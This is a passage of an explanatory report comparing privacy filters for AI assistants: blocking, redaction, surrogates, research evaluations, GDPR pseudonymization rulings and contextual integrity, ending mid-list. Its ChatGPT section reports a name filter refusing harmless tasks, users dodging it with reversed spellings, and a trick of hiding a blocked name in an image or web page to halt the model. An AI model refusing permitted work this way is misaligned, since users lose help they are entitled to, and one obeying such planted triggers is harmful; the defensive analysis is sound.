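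### Missed identifiers and the advantage of blocking

By the same arithmetic, blocking is less likely to fail than redaction when the text does contain personal data. Let *r* be the detector's recall and *k* the number of identifiers in the text. If misses are independent, blocking fails with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*, because the detector must miss every identifier. Redaction fails with probability 1 − *r*^*k*, because one miss is enough.

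If a detector has 95% recall and a message contains ten identifiers, redaction leaves at least one behind 40% of the time, while blocking lets the message through about once in ten trillion times. With one identifier, both methods fail 5% of the time, so blocking has no advantage.

The ten-trillion figure holds only if the detector misses each identifier independently. If all ten identifiers are mentions of one rare surname, the detector will probably find all of them or none, so the text effectively holds one identifier. A detector can also miss every identifier in a message that is in a language it handles badly or comes from a poor scan.

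The table shows the chance that at least one identifier gets through when misses are independent and in a simple case where they are correlated. In the correlated case, the detector finds nothing in 2% of messages and about 97% of the identifiers in the rest, so its overall recall stays at 95%.

| Identifiers in the text | Blocking, independent misses | Redaction, independent misses | Blocking, correlated misses | Redaction, correlated misses |
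|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 23% | 2.0% | 16% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 40% | 2.0% | 28% |

Correlation between the detector's misses makes blocking much worse and redaction somewhat better. Blocking still fails less often, but its failure rate can't fall below 2%, because the detector can't read 2% of messages, however many identifiers they contain. A blocking failure also exposes all ten identifiers, whereas a redaction failure typically exposes one or two.

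Streaming also reduces the advantage. Suppose a reply contains ten identifiers, each in its own batch, and the filter releases each batch once it has passed. The first identifier leaks whenever the detector misses it, which happens 5% of the time even if misses are independent. That rate is well below redaction's 40% but still far above one in ten trillion.

For long documents, a blocking filter can use a higher detection threshold than a redactor because it needs to detect only one identifier. The higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, and even if it cut recall to 60%, a text with ten identifiers would get through only about once in 10,000 times, assuming misses are independent. Short messages with few identifiers would be less well protected.

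An operator could redact when there is only one detection and block the message when there are two or more. This would no longer strictly be zero tolerance, but it would cut wrongful blocks from 63% to 26% in the earlier example of a clean text with 200 sentences. The filter would still block almost every text with ten identifiers.

### When most messages are clean

False alarms can outnumber correct blocks when personal data is rare. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 messages and 5% of them contain personal data. If the filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones, it blocks 475 messages correctly and 950 wrongly. A detector that errs on one sentence in 200 will wrongly flag about 10% of clean messages that are 21 sentences long.

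| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains personal data | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Clean | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,425 | 8,575 | 10,000 |

Two in three blocks are false. Better recall would hardly change this, because catching all 500 messages would add only 25 correct blocks. For nine in ten blocks to be correct, the operator would have to reduce false alarms to at most about 0.56% of clean messages.

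Blocking is worthwhile only if the leaks it prevents would do more harm than the refusals it causes. Since one flagged message in three contains personal data, blocking them all prevents one leak for every three refusals. If each refusal causes the user one unit of trouble, the average leak has to do more than three units of harm to justify the policy. Leaking a working password easily does that much harm, but leaking a colleague's first name in a request to shorten an email probably doesn't. This calculation compares blocking with doing nothing. Redaction would prevent much of the same harm with less trouble for the user, so the case for blocking over redaction depends on the extra leaks it stops.

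### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. If someone asked who he was, it stopped partway through its answer, deleted the text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). In the tests in 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard and Jonathan Turley of George Washington University, produced the same error. Any of the three names anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, ended the chat.

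Users soon found three more: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; David Faber, a television news anchor; and Guido Scorza, an Italian lawyer who works on data protection. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's services for developers, so the block seems to have been in the ChatGPT product, not the model. ChatGPT also failed when a user asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left, which suggests that the filter checked the output, since only the reply would have contained the name in its normal form.

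OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold "certain information about people to protect their privacy". It later said of David Mayer, "One of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", and by 3 December ChatGPT could write the name again. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* confirmed that the other five names remained blocked. In The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), a spokesman said that the company did not comment on individual cases.

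#### What remains conjecture

OpenAI never said which David Mayer, if any, the block referred to. Some users suggested David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family, but he said he had made no request, and ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild" freely. Others suggested a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen militant on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias, and the confusion had disrupted the historian's travel and bank transactions for years. Nobody has shown that either man was connected to the block.

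The popular explanation for the other names is that OpenAI blocked them because those people had complained. Hood's case supports this best. He threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements, and its own reporters first encountered the block on his name that summer. Turley had publicized a sexual harassment allegation that ChatGPT invented about him, but he filed no lawsuit and says OpenAI never contacted him. Scorza had written about using the GDPR to have his data deleted.

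The explanation fits the others less well. Mark Walters, a radio host who did sue OpenAI for defamation, was not on the list. Zittrain said he had never asked for a block. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* found no known reason for Faber's inclusion and dismissed the Ars Technica article as little more than existing speculation. That criticism seems too harsh about Hood, since the dates in his case fit the explanation, but fair about the rest.

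#### Namesakes and deliberate triggers

The filter found the names reliably and would have scored well on a recall test, but it matched a string of letters, and many people can share a name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. ChatGPT would have refused the whole task, while a redacting filter would have returned a sorted list with one gap. According to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*, a user who changed their name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings found that ChatGPT would not acknowledge the name. Reuben Binns, a computing professor at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs a way to distinguish people who share a name.

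A filter that blocks the whole message at the first match also lets outsiders trigger the block deliberately. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of a maths problem. ChatGPT read the picture and stopped, and a user who hadn't noticed the name would not have known why. According to the Ars Technica article, a website could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from processing its pages. The same trick would work on a zero-tolerance filter that scans retrieved documents. Anyone able to edit a company's help pages could add a made-up phone number and block every answer that draws on those pages.

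At least one of the blocks lasted well beyond the publicity. Turley, who described the experience in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), said his name had produced errors for more than a year. In April 2025, the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked ChatGPT who he was and repeatedly got the same refusal. That test covered only one of the five remaining names and is too old to show whether any of the blocks still exist.

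### What users do after a block

The arithmetic so far leaves out what users do after a message is blocked, when they still have a question. The ChatGPT episode provides some anecdotes. Several people tried to get around the filter with reversed spellings and other indirect wording. In the comments under Turley's column, one reader reported having to delete Turley's name to get any response, and another posted a biography of him obtained from Google's Gemini. These people were mostly curious about the block itself, so their behaviour shows which workarounds are available but is weak evidence of how often an employee with a deadline would use each one.

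Suppose a text contains ten identifiers and the detector has 95% recall. The filter will almost always block the text the first time. If the notice shows the user which spans to remove, and the user removes only those and resubmits, the text passes along with any identifier the detector missed. The chance that at least one remains is 40%, the same as with redaction, but the user has done the work by hand. Blocking keeps its advantage over redaction only if the refusal makes people look for more than the detector marked. It may do so, particularly if the notice is vague and they have to reread the whole text.

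A user who takes the same text to an unfiltered chatbot exposes all ten identifiers, whereas redaction at 95% recall would have let through half an identifier per text on average. So if more than one in twenty blocked users switches to an unfiltered service, blocking exposes more identifiers than redaction would have, even if everyone else gives up. When misses are independent and texts are long, the break-even share of users who switch equals the detector's miss rate. A more accurate detector therefore makes blocking harder to justify, because redaction then misses fewer identifiers while users who switch still expose all of them. An operator can reduce switching by blocking access to other chatbots on its network, but not on its employees' phones.

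### The case for zero tolerance

Blocking makes the most sense for credentials, such as passwords and the access keys that let one program into another. Anyone who obtains a working key can use it without knowing whose it is. A model can almost always repair code without the real key. The developer also learns from a blocked message that the key is in a file people copy from, which they would not notice if the filter silently masked it.

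Another advantage of blocking is that the filter only has to detect a secret, not find exactly where it begins and ends. A redactor that masks half a key leaves the other half in the text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for instance, often got the boundaries of passwords and keys wrong.

Yet blocking doesn't help when the detector misses a key altogether. If a message contains only one secret, such as a password, blocking and redaction fail equally often, and a password can be any word. AWS warns that the same string of digits may be an encryption key or a user ID depending on the surrounding text, and advises against giving its detector single words or short phrases. False alarms are also a problem because code contains many long, random-looking strings that are harmless. If the detector wrongly flags one line in 200, it will block 63% of clean files with 200 lines. Masking the flagged string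 and displaying a warning would avoid most of those refusals and still alert the developer. Blocking would remain safer for files that contain many secrets or secrets with unclear boundaries.

Blocking card numbers can also stop harmless messages, even though their checksum rules out most other numbers. LiteLLM uses card numbers as its example of a type to block, and the number it shows is the standard test number, which belongs to nobody. A programmer who asked how to test a payment page with that number would get a refusal. One in ten random strings of digits passes the checksum, so a list of 20 serial numbers of the right length would trigger a filter that relied on the checksum alone 88% of the time. Bedrock also recognizes a card from its last four digits, which could block a customer who writes "the card ending in 4821" to avoid giving the full number.

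Replies are different because personal data in a reply may mean that something has already gone wrong. If the pharmacy's search retrieves another Whitfield's order, masking the name would still show Dana a stranger's medicines, while blocking would withhold the whole reply. This is a good reason to block replies that contain someone else's details. But the filter would have to identify whose details they are, or it would also stop the assistant from confirming Dana's own order.

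That leaves tasks that need no personal data, such as AWS's example of answering questions from public documents. Nobody needs to give a social security number to ask about a library's opening hours, so refusing a prompt that contains one does little harm. The answers are harder to filter, because public documents contain many names, addresses and phone numbers. A council's website lists its councillors, and a resident who asks how to report a broken streetlight wants the number to call. If the council blocked every type of personal data in replies, its assistant would refuse to give out a number that the council had published. The council could instead block social security and bank account numbers in both directions and let names, phone numbers and web addresses through.

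## Replacing identifiers with placeholders or invented values

A filter can replace the personal identifiers in a message before passing it to the model, then restore the originals in the reply. The user gets an answer, which they wouldn't if the filter blocked the message, but the replacement can make that answer wrong.

### From message to restored reply

Suppose the pharmacy buys its language model from an outside company and runs a filter on its own server. When Dana Whitfield's message about the lost parcel arrives, the filter marks her name, order number and old address. It picks a replacement for each and stores the pairs in a table called the map.

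| Real value | Placeholder | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Dana Whitfield | [PERSON_1] | Laura Bennett |
| 48812 | [ORDER_1] | 73056 |
| 12 Elm Road | [ADDRESS_1] | 8 Mill Lane |

With placeholders, the model might output, "I'm sorry, [PERSON_1]. We'll ask the courier to collect order [ORDER_1] from [ADDRESS_1]." The filter looks up each placeholder in the map and puts the real value back, so Dana reads an apology with her own name in it. With surrogates, the output is an apology to Laura Bennett about order 73056, and the filter restores the real values in the same way. The model company never receives the map.

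Anyone who obtained both the map and the altered messages could undo the replacement, so designers restrict where the map is stored. LLM-Redactor, the software that Agyemang and colleagues built for their comparison of eight techniques, holds it in memory for a single request and then discards it. If the program crashes, nobody can restore the original identifiers in the reply. The researchers prefer that risk to keeping a copy on disk, which could leak.

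In a conversation, the map must last longer because later messages mention the same people. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program of the same name that keeps one encrypted map per conversation on the user's computer. Chat software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the program also keeps one copy of the conversation with real values to show on the screen and another with surrogates to send to the model. If it sent the first copy, the model would receive every real name restored in earlier replies.

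### What placeholders and surrogates keep

Some filters replace every identifier with the same label. If Dana adds, "Ruth Cole signed for it, and Ruth Cole won't give it to Dana Whitfield," these filters give both people the same label.

| Replacement | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Bare label | [REDACTED] signed for it, and [REDACTED] won't give it to [REDACTED]. |
| Numbered placeholder | [PERSON_2] signed for it, and [PERSON_2] won't give it to [PERSON_1]. |
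| Surrogate | Ann Foster signed for it, and Ann Foster won't give it to Laura Bennett. |

The bare label hides how many people the sentence involves and who has the parcel. The filter also can't restore the original values in the reply, because one label stands for several of them. Numbered placeholders solve both problems as long as the filter gives each person a single number. This is difficult because people usually write "Cole" at the second mention, and a filter that compares values letter by letter would treat "Ruth Cole" and "Cole" as two people.

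A surrogate also keeps the form of the original. SurrogateShield's invented card numbers pass the checksum, so when a user asks why a payment form rejects a card, the model receives a plausible number instead of [CARD_1]. An invented name can show whether to write "he" or "she", and it reads naturally in a letter. But most programs for removing identifiers from clinical text cannot output realistic replacements, according to *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*.

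### Wrong answers and replies that stay altered

Putting the real values back corrects the names and numbers in a reply but not the reasoning behind it. Suppose the pharmacy accepts claims for 14 days after posting, and Dana asks on 12 March whether she can still claim for a parcel posted on 3 March. If the filter changes the posting date to 20 January, the model tells her she is too late. The reply contains no date, so the filter has nothing to restore, and Dana gives up a valid claim. If the filter had replaced the date with [DATE_1], the model would have had to ask for the date or just explain the 14-day rule. An invented value can therefore cause an error that is harder to notice than the failures placeholders tend to cause.

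A filter can move every date in a message by the same number of days, which preserves the gaps between them. This fails if the model compares a shifted date with today's actual date. The shifted dates also no longer line up with the original weekdays and public holidays.

In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how altered ages affect three small language models' ability to identify the patient's age group in 250 Spanish clinical case reports. When Faker, a free generator of invented data, drew the ages at random, accuracy fell by 14 to 23 percentage points. Removing the identifiers lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points, so a false age did more harm than a missing one. A commercial tool's surrogates changed accuracy by at most 2.4 points, which suggests that its replacements mostly stayed close to the patient's real age.

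Replacing addresses causes similar problems. A user who asks which pharmacies are open near home needs an answer for the right neighbourhood, so for such requests SurrogateShield keeps the street and changes the house number by two to eight. The model company still learns the street. If the message mentions HIV, abortion, domestic violence or another sensitive topic, the program replaces the whole address. This protects the people whom exposure could harm most, but someone looking for the nearest shelter would presumably get directions for the wrong town.

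Names carry information about gender and origin. Jathanna notes that Faker, which SurrogateShield also uses, favours common Western names. A Vietnamese user who asks how to sign a letter to her grandmother may be renamed "Ashley Wise" and get advice for an American family. Stanford's hospital system chooses replacement names that fit the patient's gender but not ethnicity, according to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*. Matching both leads to better answers but also reveals the person's gender and ethnicity to the recipient.

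Surrogates can also match someone else's real identifier. Order 73056 may be another customer's, so if the assistant looked it up before the filter restored the real number, it could send the courier after the wrong parcel. A lookup for [ORDER_1] would fail. Bao and colleagues recommend masking ID numbers and email addresses with letters such as "x" instead of inventing realistic ones, because an invented one might be a real person's.

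Finally, the model may not repeat a replacement exactly. LLM-Redactor restores only exact matches, so "Person 1" without its brackets would stay in the reply. SurrogateShield makes three passes:

1. It searches for each complete surrogate, such as "Laura Bennett".
2. If it didn't find the complete surrogate, it searches for the parts, such as "Bennett".
3. It tries approximate matching on whatever is left.

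The program skips the second pass for names it has already found, because a search for "Ashley" after restoring "Ashley Wise" would corrupt "Ashley County" elsewhere in the reply. But if a reply opens with "Dear Laura Bennett" and ends with "Thank you, Ms Bennett", the first pass restores the name in the greeting and no later pass looks for the surname, so Dana is still "Ms Bennett" in the closing. Jathanna found no unrestored surrogates in the test queries but recommends monitoring for them in real use.

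### LLM-Redactor's test of eight techniques

Agyemang and colleagues generated 1,300 prompts from templates and marked 4,014 sensitive details in them. The prompts were 500 passages with ordinary identifiers, 300 configuration files and code snippets with passwords and keys, 200 passages that imply who someone is without a name (for example, "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor"), and 300 pieces of private code. The researchers counted a detail as exposed if all of it, or any four consecutive characters of it, remained in the text leaving the computer.

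They compared eight techniques:

- Local routing: a small model on the user's computer answers the easy prompts, and only the rest go out.
- Redaction: the filter inserts numbered placeholders and restores the reply.
- Rephrasing: a small local model rewrites the prompt without identifying details.
- Word noise: the software swaps random words for similar ones.
- Sealed hardware: the model runs in a protected part of a remote machine that its operator cannot normally inspect.
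- Split inference: the user's computer runs the first layers of the model and sends on the resulting numbers instead of the text.
- Homomorphic encryption: the remote machine computes on encrypted text without decrypting it.
- Multi-party computation: several servers each hold a meaningless share of the text and compute on it together.

The researchers fully tested only the first four. For sealed hardware, they wrote the software that checks the remote machine but did not run a language model inside such a machine, and they simulated the last three. The zero exposure they list for those three therefore follows from the design and does not measure how well a finished system would resist attack.

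The table gives the share of details that remained wholly or partly exposed.

| Technique | Ordinary identifiers | Passwords and keys | Implied identity | Private code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction, patterns only | 81.2% | 52.1% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Redaction with NER | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| Redaction with NER, plus word noise | 17.6% | 30.3% | 95.0% | 51.7% |
| Redaction with NER, plus rephrasing | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
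| Local routing alone | 6.3% | 24.2% | 46.8% | 59.9% |
| Local routing and redaction | 1.2% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 38.1% |
| Local routing, redaction and rephrasing | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

Redaction with NER caught every email address and phone number among the ordinary identifiers but left 12.3% of personal names and 25.9% of organisation names intact. It initially missed 79.8% of employee numbers, but adding one pattern reduced that to zero. Word noise had little effect because, at the default setting, it changed fewer than one in fifty eligible words and seldom changed the identifying ones.

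The 95% figure for implied identity is weak evidence because it comes from only 20 passages judged by a weak model. The four-character test works badly for implied identity, since a description of a person shares common words with almost any text about that person. The researchers therefore asked another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, whether each redacted passage still identified its subject. It answered yes for 95% of them, the same rate as for the unredacted originals, and for all of them after rephrasing. The result is still unsurprising. If a rewriter changed "the only vet in Ardmore" to "the sole animal doctor in town" and the town appeared elsewhere, the phrase would still describe Dana.

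#### Keeping prompts on the user's computer

Most of the improvement in the lower rows comes from local routing. A 3-billion-parameter model sorted the prompts into trivial and complex and kept the trivial ones local. Trivial prompts made up 94.4% of those with ordinary identifiers, 74.7% of those with passwords and keys, 54.0% of those with implied identity and 38.0% of those with code.

Routing provides most of the protection for details that imply a person's identity, the type of information on which redaction is least effective. Prompts that left the computer contained 46.8% of these details. Redaction and rephrasing reduced the exposed share only to 43.6%, so about 93% of the details sent out remained readable.

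The routing result shows how much text stayed on the computer, but the researchers did not score the local model's answers to the prompts it kept. If a weak model wrongly treats a hard question as trivial, the prompt stays private but the user gets a bad answer. The 94.4% may also reflect the test material, because the prompts with ordinary identifiers came from only 18 simply worded templates.

For users who can accept no leaks, Agyemang and colleagues recommend answering locally where possible, using sealed hardware for the rest, and refusing only if neither works. LLM-Redactor also has a strict mode that falls between redacting and blocking on first detection. It replaces spans detected with high confidence and refuses the prompt if any span scores below 0.5. Doubtful detections therefore block the prompt, whereas a higher threshold would normally let them through.

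### How much replacement harms the answers

Agyemang and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 4B, another small model, answer prompts in their original and redacted forms and then pick the better answer. It picked the answer to the original prompt in 78% of 50 comparisons on ordinary identifiers and 80% of 50 on passwords and keys. When Llama 3.2 3B judged 20 pairs of Qwen's answers, it picked the answer to the original prompt in 75% and the answer to the redacted prompt in 20%.

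Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026), in *Redakto*, found almost no loss when they trained classifiers on original text and tested them on text with the people, dates, places and organisations masked. The tasks were to label the purpose of a doctor's remark to a patient, from a list of 20, and to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. Redakto is a free tool for replacing personal data, with detectors trained on German text, but the researchers used a separate English detector for these tests.

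On the court cases, the best classifier scored 0.86 with the original text, 0.86 with labels such as [PERSON], 0.85 with random characters and 0.84 with "XXXX". No classifier lost more than 0.03 with any kind of mask. These documents averaged 86 items to mask, and the loss was no larger in documents with the most masked items.

The tasks explain much of the difference. Whether a state violated someone's rights depends on what its officials did, and the applicant's name rarely matters. A classifier also returns only a label, whereas written answers use details such as names and order numbers directly. Bao and colleagues saw both effects in one set of documents. Random ages made the models much worse at judging age groups but changed their accuracy on broad categories of diagnosis by less than half a point.

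The test by Agyemang and colleagues shows that redaction affects written answers, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. A judge picks the better of two answers without rating how much better it is, so a slight flaw in every redacted answer could produce a preference of 80%. The flaw may even have been one that users would never see. Agyemang and colleagues don't report restoring the placeholders before the comparison, and a judge could reasonably have marked down an answer containing "[PERSON_1]".

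#### SurrogateShield against placeholders

Jathanna compared surrogates with Presidio's placeholders on 1,124 queries that Claude Sonnet had generated with invented personal data. SurrogateShield's detectors reached an F1 of 98.87%, though Jathanna had used the same queries to choose some of their thresholds. No complete real value got through, but this test is less strict than LLM-Redactor's. Changing "12 Elm Road" to "12 Elm Lane" would count as no leak here, whereas Agyemang and colleagues would count the address as partly exposed.

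Jathanna estimated usefulness with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts. Queries with surrogates scored 94.85% for similarity to the originals, compared with 81.59% for queries with placeholders. Part of that gap comes from detection, because Presidio marks dates of every kind. Only about half of the dates it marked were dates of birth, so it damaged some queries that SurrogateShield left alone.

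A larger problem is that BERTScore compares the altered prompt with the original, so it is little evidence of how good the answers are. Changing Dana's posting date from 3 March to 20 January would barely lower the similarity, yet it would reverse the answer to her question. Jathanna calls BERTScore a lower bound on usefulness, which this example contradicts, and leaves a study of real answers to future work.

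Jathanna also asked Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to recover the original details from altered versions of 100 queries that had originally contained 196 real values. It recovered one name and two places from the placeholder versions and nothing from the surrogate versions. Jathanna explains this by arguing that a placeholder shows an attacker where to look. That makes sense, but three recoveries are too few to confirm it. If both methods were equally safe, all three recoveries would still come from the same method about a quarter of the time.

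Jathanna argues that a stronger model would do no better, because an invented name bears no relation to the real one. This is right about the name itself, but the rest of the message can still identify the person, as Jathanna acknowledges with the example of a hospital's only radiologist describing a rare case.

### Hiding in plain sight

Surrogates may have another advantage when the detector misses an identifier. Suppose a hospital's notes contain 1,000 names and its detector finds 950. If the hospital replaces those with placeholders, the remaining 50 are the only names in the released notes, and a reader knows they are real. If it uses surrogates, the reader sees 1,000 names and has no obvious way to pick out the 50 real ones. A guess that any particular name is real would be wrong 95% of the time. David Carrell and others described this method for medical records in 2013 and called it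 hiding in plain sight.

Stanford uses the "Hidden in Plain Sight" method for clinical notes. Farrow, Wilde and colleagues (2022) applied it to Scottish records in *Use of “Hidden in Plain Sight” de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data* and concluded that the risk of misidentification was minimal.

The method works only if real and invented names look alike. Many detectors are more likely to miss Asian names, and the missed names will stand out if the generator produces mostly Western ones.

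Using the same surrogate for every mention of a person can also expose the real name. If a record mentions Dana Whitfield ten times and the detector misses one mention, the filtered text contains "Laura Bennett" nine times and "Dana Whitfield" once, in the same role. A reader can work out that Dana Whitfield is the real name. Using a different surrogate for each mention would hide it better, but the text would then appear to describe ten people. The method therefore offers less protection when an assistant has to understand its prompt than when a hospital only wants to study the wording of its notes.

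In 2019 Carrell and colleagues published what they called a parrot attack, in which the attacker uses a hospital's released notes to train a new detector that imitates the hospital's. The new detector tends to find the kinds of names that the original found, which are now surrogates, and to miss the kinds that the original missed, so the names it misses are more likely to be real. The attack needs plenty of text from one filter, so it wouldn't work on a single message. A model company that logged a large customer's prompts for a year might have enough.

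#### Testing whether detectors notice the difference

Bao and colleagues tested whether detectors find surrogates as often as real values, which is one condition for this disguise. The answer also matters to organisations that run a second detector over filtered text as a safety check. The researchers ran 11 detectors on 1,750 documents before and after a commercial tool replaced personal data in them. They counted only the 5,273 labelled items that the tool had changed, so that items it failed to replace would not distort the comparison.

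The detectors found 75.9% of the real values and 74.7% of the surrogates. With this much data, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so the researchers tested whether the difference was small enough to ignore. They set the limit at 2 percentage points, which they describe as a convention. The loss was 1.24 points, and its 90% confidence interval, 0.84 to 1.65, was within that limit.

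Results varied around the average, with one detector losing 4.0 points and another gaining 2.8. The overall result did not meet the 2-point limit when the researchers required detectors to find the exact boundaries of each item.

A detector may find replacement values about as often as real ones even when a person could tell them apart. The tool turned about three quarters of the email addresses it changed into strings such as "nxxxxx0", which a detector can still mark as an address but nobody would mistake for a real one. Faker's values were easier to detect than real data because they are more typical. On a subset of the documents, Presidio found 78.9% of Faker's values and 75.9% of the real ones. An attacker could use either difference to help tell replacements from real values.

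All the authors work for Custodian Labs, which sells the tool, though they published unfavorable results. It replaced 77.8% of the personal data in a set of English clinical queries and 52.2% in the Spanish case reports. The items it missed were also harder for the other detectors to find, so a second detector would be a weak safeguard for the data that most needs one.

### When replaced data is still personal data

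Under the GDPR, Dana's message remains personal data for the pharmacy after either kind of replacement, because the pharmacy holds the map. It is less clear whether the altered message is also personal data for the model company, which has no map, and the EU's answer has shifted since 2025.

In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national privacy regulators, issued draft guidelines on pseudonymization. Their test is whether the organisation or anyone else could combine the altered data with the key by "reasonably likely" means. The law firm Lewis Silkin pointed out in *Pseudonymisation* (2025) that the draft did not explain which means are "reasonably likely", which left recipients without a key uncertain of their position.

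The EU Court of Justice ruled on such a recipient on 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. As Mondaq's *It's nothing personal* recounts, the SRB removed the direct identifiers, gave each comment a code, and sent the comments to the consultants Deloitte while keeping the key. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

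The court held that pseudonymized data is personal data for a recipient only if that recipient could realistically identify the people in it. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the ruling carries over to the GDPR because the two laws define these terms identically.

The EDPB has since adopted the same approach. Under its draft guidelines on anonymization, published in July 2026, whether data is anonymous depends on who holds it and what they can realistically do with it, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation ran until 30 October. The 2025 guidelines on pseudonymization were still a consultation draft in February 2026, when the EDPB published feedback on how the ruling should affect them.

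The GDPR has not changed. White reported that the member states' negotiating position keeps the existing definition of personal data but adds an amendment on pseudonymization. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes the new wording as clarifying pseudonymization and when someone counts as identifiable.

The pharmacy's arrangement resembles the SRB's because the pharmacy keeps the map and the model company receives only coded text. But that text still includes "the only vet in Ardmore", so the message is probably still personal data for the model company. If Dana had used her own account with the model company, her account details would have identified her even without that phrase.

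Better filtering could change the outcome for the model company without releasing the pharmacy from its duties. The court judged the duty to inform people from the position of the organisation that collected the data, at the time of collection. The pharmacy would therefore still have to tell Dana that the model company receives her messages, even if the company could never identify her.

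## Judging whether a disclosure fits its context

Redaction replaces Dana Whitfield's old address whether the reader is the courier looking for her parcel or a stranger on the internet. A filter that treats these readers differently needs a theory of when a disclosure is appropriate, and researchers who build such filters usually take theirs from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.

### The five parts of a disclosure

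Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, sought to explain why people object to closed-circuit television and shopper cards even though these record things they do in front of others. She argued that every social setting has norms about information, and that a practice violates privacy when it breaks them. These include norms of appropriateness, which cover what people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution, which cover where that information may go next. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates appropriateness with medicine, where it is appropriate for patients to share their physical condition but not their salary.

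Nissenbaum's later work describes any flow of information by five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the sender passes it on, such as confidentiality or consent

A change in any one of them can make an acceptable disclosure unacceptable. Suppose Dana's message about her lost parcel could go to the pharmacy's delivery desk, which wants to trace the parcel, or to its marketing team, which wants to plan offers. It could also go to a public forum if Dana asks her own AI assistant to post there and find out whether other customers have lost parcels.

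| Detail | Delivery desk | Marketing team | Public forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's name | Needed | Only if she agreed to marketing | Not needed |
| Order number | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Old address | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| "The only vet in Ardmore" | Harmless but not needed | Not needed | Would identify her |
| Her father's Parkinson's medicine | Appropriate, because it makes the parcel urgent | Inappropriate | "A relative's medicine" is enough |

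The marketing column is the hardest for an ordinary filter because the data never leaves the company, so a filter on outgoing traffic has nothing to block. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which examines AI systems with long-term memory, uses the term "contextual migration" for the harm that occurs when a company takes information it holds legitimately in one setting and moves it to another with different norms. The GDPR restricts some of this by requiring companies to collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. But a legal purpose is less precise than the five parameters, and it need not distinguish Dana's details from those of her father, who never dealt with the assistant.

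Some recipients, such as a language model company that reads a pharmacy's messages, are too new to have settled norms. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025), a law professor's critique, describes the theory's procedure for such cases. The first step is to find an older setting that resembles the new one, which here might be an outside call centre that answers the pharmacy's phones under a confidentiality agreement. If the new flow of information follows the older setting's norms, it is acceptable. If it doesn't, the second step is to ask whether it still serves the purposes of the setting or wider moral and political values.

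Redaction can be one of the terms on which information is disclosed. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a study by Tran and others, who asked 300 ChatGPT users to judge hypothetical disclosures. Safeguards such as anonymization affected the users' judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. Sending Dana's message with placeholders may therefore be acceptable where sending the original would not be.

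### The argument against lists of patterns

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argued early on that no list of patterns can specify what is private in ordinary text. The paper is about training data, but its argument applies to any filter. In its main example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's reply, which asks about custody of the children, and his later message telling Charlie the news. The custody question contains no name, number or mention of divorce, so a reader understands it only by knowing that custody disputes usually follow separations.

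Brown and colleagues also point out that a text may not contain the fact that decides whether it is private. Neither a person nor a program could tell from the words "she told me on Tuesday" whether a message is gossip or a breach of medical confidence, because that depends on who wrote it.

Their claim that language models could not understand context is out of date. Models have improved greatly since 2022, and a current one would easily connect custody with divorce. The point about missing facts still holds, because even a better model can't recover information that nobody supplied.

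### How a contextual filter works

A contextual filter receives the draft message along with the task, the recipient, the purpose, and any standing rules about what that recipient may have. It then works in roughly four steps:

1. It lists the details in the draft message, including those that have no fixed format.
2. It works out which of them the task requires.
3. It checks whether the recipient may have each one.
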